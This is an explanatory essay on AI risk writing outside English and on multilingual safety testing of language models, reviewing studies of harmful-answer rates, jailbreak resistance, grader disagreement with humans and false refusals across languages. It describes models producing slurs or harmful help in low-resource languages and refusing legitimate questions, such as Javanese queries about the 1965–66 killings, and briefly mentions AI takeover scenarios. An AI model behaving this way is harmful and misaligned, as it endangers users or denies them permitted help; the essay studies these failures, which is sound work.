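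Averaging a person's answer with an AI's works best if their errors are different. Suppose the right answer is 10, the person says 13 and the AI says 8. The average, 10.5, is closer than either answer. But an AI that had learned the person's bias from human writing might say 12, and the average would be 12.5. Their agreement would then make a wrong answer look more reliable.

Other Japanese authors do not treat AI as a companion. Ito (2023), in *AI時代の自律と依存* ("Autonomy and dependence in the age of AI"), compares it to livestock and crops, which people breed and feed but never entirely control. The American researcher Kate Darling had compared robots to animals in *The New Breed* (2021). Satoshi Kurihara of Keio University, like Yamakawa, uses the word "symbiosis" for living with AI, but he wants people to guard against autonomous AI getting out of control. His main concern in *AI Ethics* (2026),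 which Keio published in English, is that people who rely too much on AI will become worse at thinking for themselves.

Japanese books for the general public are also divided. In *AIは人間を殺さない、飼い殺す* (roughly, "AI won't kill people, it will keep them as livestock"), Tekina (2026) warns of a comfortable totalitarianism, similar to the dictatorship Aldous Huxley described in English in 1932. In September 2026, the publisher Kodansha promoted a book that denies that superintelligence means extinction. A month later, it promoted another aimed at people who find the idea of extinction by AI ridiculous.

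### Testing the companion claim

The manifesto says that Japan has a cultural tradition of welcoming robots and other non-human beings as companions. Speakers at the Tokyo event mentioned *Astro Boy* and the many gods of Shinto, and contrasted them with Christian ideas of humans as rulers of the world. Hitoshi Matsubara, an AI researcher who signed the manifesto early, said he had agreed almost by reflex because of his childhood love of *Astro Boy*. His reason for signing is weak evidence about the attitudes of Japanese people in general.

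Surveys give the claim only partial support.

| Study | People surveyed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, 2007 | 467 people in seven countries | Japanese participants were less positive about robots than the stereotype suggests; Americans were the most positive |
| Karl MacDorman and colleagues, 2009 | Staff at one Japanese and one American university | Both groups had more pleasant associations with humans than with robots |
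| Pew Research Center, 2025 | Adults in 25 countries | Being more concerned than excited about AI ranged from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States, with Japan in between |
| Dunigan Folk and colleagues, 2025 | Adults in China, Japan and the United States | Chinese and Japanese participants viewed social chatbots more favourably than Americans did |

The first two studies are old, and about half of Bartneck's participants came from online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, a robot dog, so they were probably fonder of robots than most people. The Pew survey measured worry, not friendship, and someone can be calm about AI because they consider it a harmless tool. The chatbot study supports the claim best, but it found the same tendency in China, so a specifically Japanese tradition cannot be the whole explanation.

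The claim also circulates within a small group. The science fiction writer Satoshi Hase sat on JSAI's ethics committee in 2016 and was among the manifesto's nine early signers. Another early signer was Roman Yampolskiy, a US-based researcher who did not grow up in Japan.

### Korea's dispute over who a law protects

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks, and sets duties for "high-impact" uses such as health care and lending. Most of the debate was about these everyday uses. Start-ups complained that the rules were vague, while the lawyers' group Minbyun argued that the law did too little for the people affected by AI. The law protects "users", but this mostly means the hospitals, banks and agencies that use a system, and doesn't include a patient whom the system misdiagnoses.

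The Act and Minbyun's criticism of it both appeared first in Korean. English translations of the Act were available before it took effect, and *The Guardian* summarised the dispute in English in January 2026. European campaign groups had already made a similar general criticism in English in 2021, when they asked the EU to give rights to people affected by AI under its AI Act. English readers were more likely to miss the detailed legal argument, which depends on the Korean definition of a user.

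Korean writing about loss of control is harder to assess. *AI로 인해 발생하는 사회구조 변화와 대응* ("Changes in social structure caused by AI, and responses"), a free online book by Kim (2026), has 13 chapters, one of which is about whether robots with AGI would share human values and obey people. Most of the other chapters are about subjects such as jobs, schools, housing and democracy. The book draws at least partly on English-language evidence, since its preface mentions an AI that designed 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, an experiment published in English in 2022. One book cannot show what Koreans in general think about AI risk.

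### Spanish and Russian: one group and one author

The evidence for Spanish is thin. The clearest example is Riesgos Catastróficos Globales ("Global Catastrophic Risks"), a small organisation that advises governments in Spanish-speaking countries. In 2023 it published a report in Spanish on how Argentina could feed people if a nuclear war or huge volcanic eruption blocked sunlight, and shared the findings in English on the Effective Altruism Forum. David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce had covered the general problem in English in *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), but the Spanish report added evidence about Argentina's food supply.

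The group has also worked on how Spain should manage risks from AI. Its staff can write in English and used the forum to ask for donations in August 2023, so translation would not have solved its funding problem. Its work is useful evidence of what one group could do in Spanish, but not much evidence of how Spanish-speaking philosophers or engineers think about AI.

Alexey Turchin is the best-known Russian author on existential risk. He translated essays by Bostrom and Yudkowsky into Russian and published his own book, *Война и ещё 25 сценариев конца света* ("War and 25 other doomsday scenarios"), in 2008. Much of his work reached English readers later. In 2018 he and Denkenberger published a classification in English that sorts catastrophic risks from AI by how capable the AI is. It includes disasters that could happen before an AI begins to improve itself, during a takeover, and after one.

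A good case for the English-counterpart test is one of Turchin's stranger ideas, that astronomers might receive a message from aliens containing instructions for building a hostile AI. He described the danger in English on LessWrong in 2013 and in a journal article in 2018. But the American physicist Richard Carrigan had asked in 2006 whether scientists should treat signals from space like possible computer viruses, and the British television series *A for Andromeda* had a similar plot in 1961. English readers could have known of the danger without Turchin, though they might have missed its connection to AI safety.

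Turchin mostly brought existing ideas into Russian and later wrote in English himself, so his career is a poor guide to Russian authors who never write in English. There may be other original work in Russian, but one author's work is not enough to estimate how much.

### Neglected priorities in English

Some authors from outside Europe and North America are hard to find even though they write in English. *A new writing series* (Okolo, 2025) introduces six authors' commentaries on Africa, Southeast Asia, Latin America, Oceania and the Caribbean, written for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Okolo calls these and other regions where most of the world's people live the "Global Majority". She argues that AI safety pays too much attention to speculative existential risks and too little to present harm.

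The planned commentaries had different concerns:

| Region | Author | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Grace Chege | Open AI models could help local safety research but leave it dependent on foreign developers |
| Southeast Asia | Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon | The region has little part in global safety discussions and needs better infrastructure and local testing |
| Latin America | Maia Levy-Daniel | Governments need technical safety measures and rules suited to the region |
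| Oceania | Ben Kereopa-Yorke | Safety should include environmental justice and Indigenous control of digital technology |
| Caribbean | Craig Ramlal | Countries need more control over their data and a role in building AI |

Critics in rich countries had also argued in English that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. Okolo's description of the field fits the famous warnings and government summits better than the journals, since Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that the largest group of safety papers dealt with noisy data and outliers. The concerns about small islands and dependence on foreign models are harder to replace, because researchers in London or California can describe the general problem but would need local evidence to know how serious it is.

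### What translation would not fix

Free, perfect translation would remove only some of the barriers. English readers could then follow JSAI's 2017 debate, Minbyun's full legal argument and Turchin's first book, but translation would not help with a Kenyan study that was already in English, or with one that nobody had the money to carry out.

Okolo's examples mostly concern money, equipment and access. According to her article, African researchers contribute less than 0.05 per cent of publications at AI conferences. She recommends support for infrastructure, training and local datasets. The ILINA Program, where Chege works, runs seminars and fellowships for African researchers new to AI safety. These cost money whatever language they are held in, as do AI Safety Colombia's courses and research, although a Colombian group may also have to translate its teaching materials.

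Researchers who have money and good English can still be excluded because of where they live. In 2019 Canada refused visas to more than a dozen researchers, most of them African, who planned to attend the NeurIPS conference in Vancouver.

One person can also face several of these barriers at once. A researcher in Senegal who studies an automated welfare system might need a grant to do the work, a visa to present it and a translation from French to reach readers in London. Attributing her missing paper to language alone would overstate how much translation would help. Funding the study alone would not be enough either if the only report was in French and nobody in London knew to look for it.

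## The languages in which AI models are tested for safety

Researchers test the safety of AI models mostly in English, even when it isn't their own first language, so they know much less about how chatbots respond to people who write in Swahili or Korean. This is separate from the gap between English and Japanese essays on AI risk.

### Nearly 300 papers, most of them only about English

In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language and computing. They chose these venues because they expected them to cover more languages than machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS. They searched the abstracts for "safe" or "safety", read nearly 300 papers and discarded the 28 per cent that were not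 about language model safety.

For each remaining paper, they recorded the topic and the languages studied. If a paper did not name its language, they looked up the data it used. They also had pairs of people label the same papers in batches of 20. Average agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.80 to 0.96 depending on the question. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

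| Year | English only | Another language, or several | English-only share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 77% |

Yong and colleagues describe the gap as widening, and in number of papers it did, from 5 to 83. But both groups grew more than fourfold between 2023 and 2024, and the English-only share was slightly lower at the end than at the start.

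English appeared in nearly ten times as many papers as Mandarin Chinese, the second most common language. Most other languages appeared mainly in studies of many languages at once. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. Such a paper can give a score for Afrikaans but has little room to explain it.

Of the English-only papers, 50.6 per cent never mentioned English, whereas every paper that covered other languages named the languages it studied. This difference is partly inevitable, because a paper that compares Thai with Korean has to name both. But if a paper doesn't name English, a reader could easily mistake a finding about English for one about language models in general.

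The search words probably affected the result. Someone who studies abusive posts in Bulgarian may never use the word "safety", and many Chinese engineers write about "adversarial robustness" instead, so the review could have missed some work in other languages. But a count that included NeurIPS might have found an even larger share of English.

### What tests in other languages look like

In *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 safety studies from June 2021 to June 2025 that went beyond English. They found the studies through Google Scholar and other sources. Their datasets covered 111 languages, very unevenly. Chinese appeared in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, while Burmese and Tagalog appeared in one each. Fewer than 8 per cent of the datasets included any language with almost no digital text.

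Most of the 43 studies measured the problem without trying to fix it, and only 11 proposed a remedy. Many used machine-translated questions from English tests. Language models judged the answers in 23 studies, and only four studies relied entirely on human judges. Mustafa and Wu's *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* reviewed 37 sets of test questions and also found that most were designed for settings dominated by English.

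Krasnodębska and colleagues noticed that small models adapted to one language were often safer in that language than much larger general-purpose models. This suggests that differences in safety between languages come partly from how much effort developers put into each language.

### Why safety training in English transfers poorly

Companies usually build a chatbot by first training a model on an enormous amount of text, much of it English, and then training it to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. This second stage rarely happens in languages other than English, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

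In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) traced the safety gap between languages to stages of model training, using Llama 2, an open model from 2023. Before safety training, 77 per cent of its relevant answers to harmful requests were harmful in languages with plenty of training text, and 80 per cent in languages with little. In the version its developer trained for safety, the figures were 36 and 57 per cent. Safety training reduced the share of harmful answers in both groups but widened the gap between them from 3 percentage points to 21.

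The researchers also tried training the model in the other languages, with translated examples. They used a second model, called a reward model, to score the chatbot's answers so that it could learn to get high scores. The reward model picked the better of two answers 63 per cent of the time in the well-resourced languages and 49 per cent in the poorly resourced ones, which is no better than chance. Training on its scores reduced the share of harmful answers in the poorly resourced languages by only about 2 percentage points.

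Shen and colleagues blame the shortage of text in the first stage, but later work suggests this is not the whole explanation. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three small open models from 2024 in 23 languages, which they grouped by how much of the web is written in each.

| Languages | Examples | Harmful requests refused |
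|---|---|---|
| 10 with the most text | English, German, Japanese | 87.9% |
| 7 in between | Arabic, Korean, Hindi | 78.9% |
| 6 with the least text | Swahili, Burmese, Yoruba | 43.9% |

Even in the last group, the models' internal activity usually differed between harmful and harmless requests. The models often had the information needed to refuse but did not use it. If that is right, developers may be able to fix part of the problem without collecting large amounts of new text.

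In *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) argue instead that developers must build safety into the first stage of training, and cite a technique that reduced harmful answers by 78 to 89 per cent. But Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues (2024), whose organisation developed the model, describe the technique in *Translating Safety* as fine-tuning, which belongs to the second stage. They translated examples of safe refusals into 101 languages and trained the model on them. This made its answers worse in general, but the result is good evidence that later training can greatly reduce harmful answers.

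### Questions written for another country

Translation can also distort the questions in a test. Peppin and colleagues warn that a harmful request can lose its harmful meaning in translation or stop making sense. A model that gives a harmless reply to a garbled question will look safer than it is.

Even a perfectly translated safety test can miss local dangers. Peppin and colleagues describe a project that paid native speakers of eight languages to write questions themselves and label each harm as "global" or "local". A local harm, such as an insult that only people in one region would recognise, depends on a particular culture or history. Training on local harms also made models safer against global ones, so the work could benefit English speakers too.

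*Pak3H* (2026) adapted a set of questions to Pakistan, where the local dangers include sectarian hatred and hostility between *biradari*, or kinship groups. A classifier marked 89 per cent of answers to the adapted Urdu version as unsafe, up from 74 per cent. The classifier is built on an older model trained mostly on English, and checks found good consistency on concrete harms such as breaches of privacy. Some of the increase could come from the classifier's mistakes about subtler harms in Urdu.

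Tests can also define harm too narrowly. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that existing multilingual tests measure safety by whether a model refuses. Suppose someone asks in Hausa how to prepare a herbal drink to replace insulin. A model that gives the recipe has agreed with a dangerous belief, even though the person didn't ask for anything forbidden.

### The Javanese example

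Lucas and colleagues write that GPT-5 will produce ethnic slurs and anti-Chinese conspiracy theories in Javanese, which has 83 million speakers, but refuses to do so in English. They add that it declines to help a Javanese-speaking student who asks about the mass killings of 1965–66 in Indonesia, but gives an English speaker a thoughtful answer.

An ordinary English test would be unlikely to find either failure. It might include general questions about racism, but not the particular rumours that have preceded violence in Indonesia. Its designers would also have no reason to check whether students can ask about the killings.

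Lucas and colleagues describe a plausible failure in this example, but the only source they cite for it does not show that it happened. That source, a paper by Shen and colleagues, came out before GPT-5 existed. Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on harmful requests translated from English, and their main text reports no questions about the killings and no test of harmless requests.

Shen and colleagues found that 21 per cent of GPT-4's answers in Javanese were irrelevant and 34 per cent of the rest were harmful, so about 27 per cent of all its Javanese answers were harmful. In nine well-resourced languages, including Chinese and Turkish, at most 2 per cent of the relevant answers were harmful. Their summary gives a harmful rate of 35 per cent for poorly resourced languages as a group, but the nine such languages in their results average 30 per cent.

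A proper test of the Javanese claim would be fairly simple. Javanese speakers would write two sets of questions, one with harmful requests that draw on local prejudices and one with legitimate questions about Indonesian history. Researchers would put both sets to a model in Javanese and English, then count how often it helped with the harmful requests and how often it refused the legitimate questions. Both counts are needed because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful requests.

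Part of such a test already exists in IndoSafety, a 2025 set of questions about harms in Indonesia that includes Javanese. Aziz and colleagues used IndoSafety in their study. Its description is in English, so English-speaking developers could have known about it before Lucas and colleagues published their example.

### Refusing harmless questions

False refusals can also cause harm. For example, a farmer who asks about pesticides and gets a warning about poison instead of an answer may turn to a worse source. Lucas and colleagues also fear that governments could use overcautious filters to censor quietly, and they want developers to report false refusals alongside missed harms for each language. China's standard for chatbots already limits false refusals, but only on subjects such as Chinese politics and history.

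The measured refusal rates are less alarming than the argument. In the six languages with the least text, the models that Aziz and colleagues tested refused an average of 9.8 per cent of harmless requests, and the software that counted refusals tended to overcount them. But the requests were the same in all 23 languages, so they could show little about how a model treats questions on local subjects, such as a massacre in Java or a religious custom in Mali.

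Filters that screen messages may wrongly block more speech than the chatbots themselves do. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) argues that ordinary speech in under-represented languages and dialects can resemble what a system classifies as harmful, so speakers are silenced when they have said nothing wrong. It suggests judging behaviour instead of words, but does not test whether that would be fairer, because suitable test sets do not yet exist.

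Safety filters can be less accurate in some dialects of English than in others. Lucas and colleagues tested 20 filters on 50 dialects of English. The filters correctly classified 82.8 per cent of examples in standard American English but an average of 67.1 per cent in the dialects. Training on the dialects nearly closed the overall gap, although the filters still missed more harmful content in six of them.

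### When automated graders disagree with people

Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the largest government test of these problems, jointly with Japan and Britain. The institute announced the test in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (February 2025). Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) give the full results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

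The institutes translated more than 6,000 test questions from English and used them to test two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The questions covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round a model's safety rules. A third model graded every answer as acceptable or unacceptable. People from the institutes then graded the answers, and their grades replaced the model's where they differed.

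Human graders judged 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly somewhat worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. The models were weakest at resisting attempts to get round their rules, especially in languages other than English. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages, so a developer could not assume that English was always the safest.

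The automated grader's reliability varied more.

| Language | Answers on which the grader and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The grader and people usually disagreed when a model began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway, because the grader often accepted these answers. If people accepted 70 of 100 Japanese answers and the grader wrongly accepted another 19, its total would be 89. That error would be larger than the gap between languages that the test was meant to measure. In practice, the grader would also reject some answers that people accepted, so the net error would be smaller.

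The amount of text available in a language did not by itself determine the size of the gap. Japanese has plenty of text but had the largest gap, while Kiswahili has much less and had one of the smallest. Politeness may be part of the reason. Vij and colleagues noticed that the models avoided direct refusals in Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi, all of which had gaps above 5 per cent. A grader looking for a firm "no" could misread a tactful change of subject. The people grading Japanese may also have been stricter, since each institute graded only one to three languages.

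Canada's institute found another problem when it graded the Cantonese answers. One question was meant to get the models to infringe the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Under Canadian law the copyright had expired in 2016, so helping with the request would have been legal. An automated grader that did not account for which country's law applied could have marked a correct answer as a failure.

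Vij and colleagues present their results as indicative. Most come from a single run, the test covered only two models, and few people graded each language.

Automated graders sometimes fail to return a judgement. *AfriGuard* (2026) tested several models as judges on 50 questions in each of ten languages. Up to 70 per cent of their judgements on unsafe questions in African languages failed or were blocked, even though the models had been told they were acting as judges. The researchers had used language models to write the questions so that the people collecting the data would see less unsafe material, but human graders would have to read it.

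### Have the gaps narrowed?

Most of these results come from models that are now old. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the models that Vij's and Aziz's teams tested date from 2024. Companies now have better models and have had more time to train them in other languages.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (October 2026) compared the answers of four closed models that had looked up a page and were told to reply either in English or in the page's language. A GPT-5.5 grader judged 48.7 per cent of the English answers harmful, and 54.1 per cent of those in the page's language. The harmful share was higher than in English for Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, but lower for Swahili.

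| Study | Models | Measure | Better-resourced languages, or English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-4 | Relevant answers that were harmful | About 1% | About 30% |
| Aziz and colleagues | Three small open models | Harmful requests refused | 87.9% | 43.9% |
| *Disentangling Language Effects* | Four closed models | Answers that were harmful | 48.7% | 54.1% |

A difference of about 5 points is much smaller than the earlier ones, but it does not prove that the gap has narrowed. The October comparison changed only the language of the reply, and it included only cases in which the models had used the tool. That selection may also partly explain why so many answers were harmful in both languages. None of these studies measured progress by putting the same questions to an old model and a new one and having native speakers check the grades, as would be necessary.

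Average scores could also hide which languages have improved least. Yong and colleagues recalculated the scores of several older models in ten languages. Vicuna, an open model from 2023, averaged 69 out of 100 for harmlessness but scored only 18 in Bengali. A company could raise its model's average by improving it in French and German but not in Bengali.

### Research priorities, not missing ideas

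All this is good evidence that researchers and companies have given other languages too little attention. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 leading models whose developers had published technical reports. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five reports described safety training and adversarial testing in more than one language. Governments and companies have begun to respond. In February 2026, AI companies signed commitments in New Delhi that included developing tests for under-represented languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

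The languages used in safety tests are weak evidence that English readers are missing ideas about alignment, because the language of a test is a poor guide to the language of the paper that reports it. The 2024 papers that Yong's team counted as multilingual or non-English appeared at international conferences, where English is the working language. Krasnodębska's team works in Warsaw and Aziz's in Abu Dhabi, and both published in English.

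These reviews also did not look for work published in other languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues searched in English, and Lucas and colleagues included only publications in English. Of the 207 studies Lucas and colleagues reviewed, 18 evaluated poorly resourced languages in a meaningful way. They think the true share is probably even lower, because their search had the same bias towards English. It could just as well be higher, since an Indonesian journal is more likely than an American one to publish a study of Javanese.

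Krasnodębska and colleagues observe that researchers tend to repeat methods from English work instead of developing new ones for each language. A Telugu version of an English test can reveal a new failure, but the idea behind the test already exists in English work. The same is true of the more radical proposal that communities should decide for themselves what counts as harm. Lucas and colleagues make this proposal in English, and it resembles complaints about neglected priorities from authors in Africa and the Caribbean.

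Leaving a language out of safety tests can mean missing facts that matter to everyone. The Frontier Model Forum warns that English-only tests of dangerous abilities may underestimate a model, because some technical knowledge is available mainly in other languages. A Javanese speaker may also know which rumours could start a riot without ever having written about AI. Translating more papers would not bring that knowledge to a developer in California, so someone would have to ask her, and preferably pay her, to help write the test.
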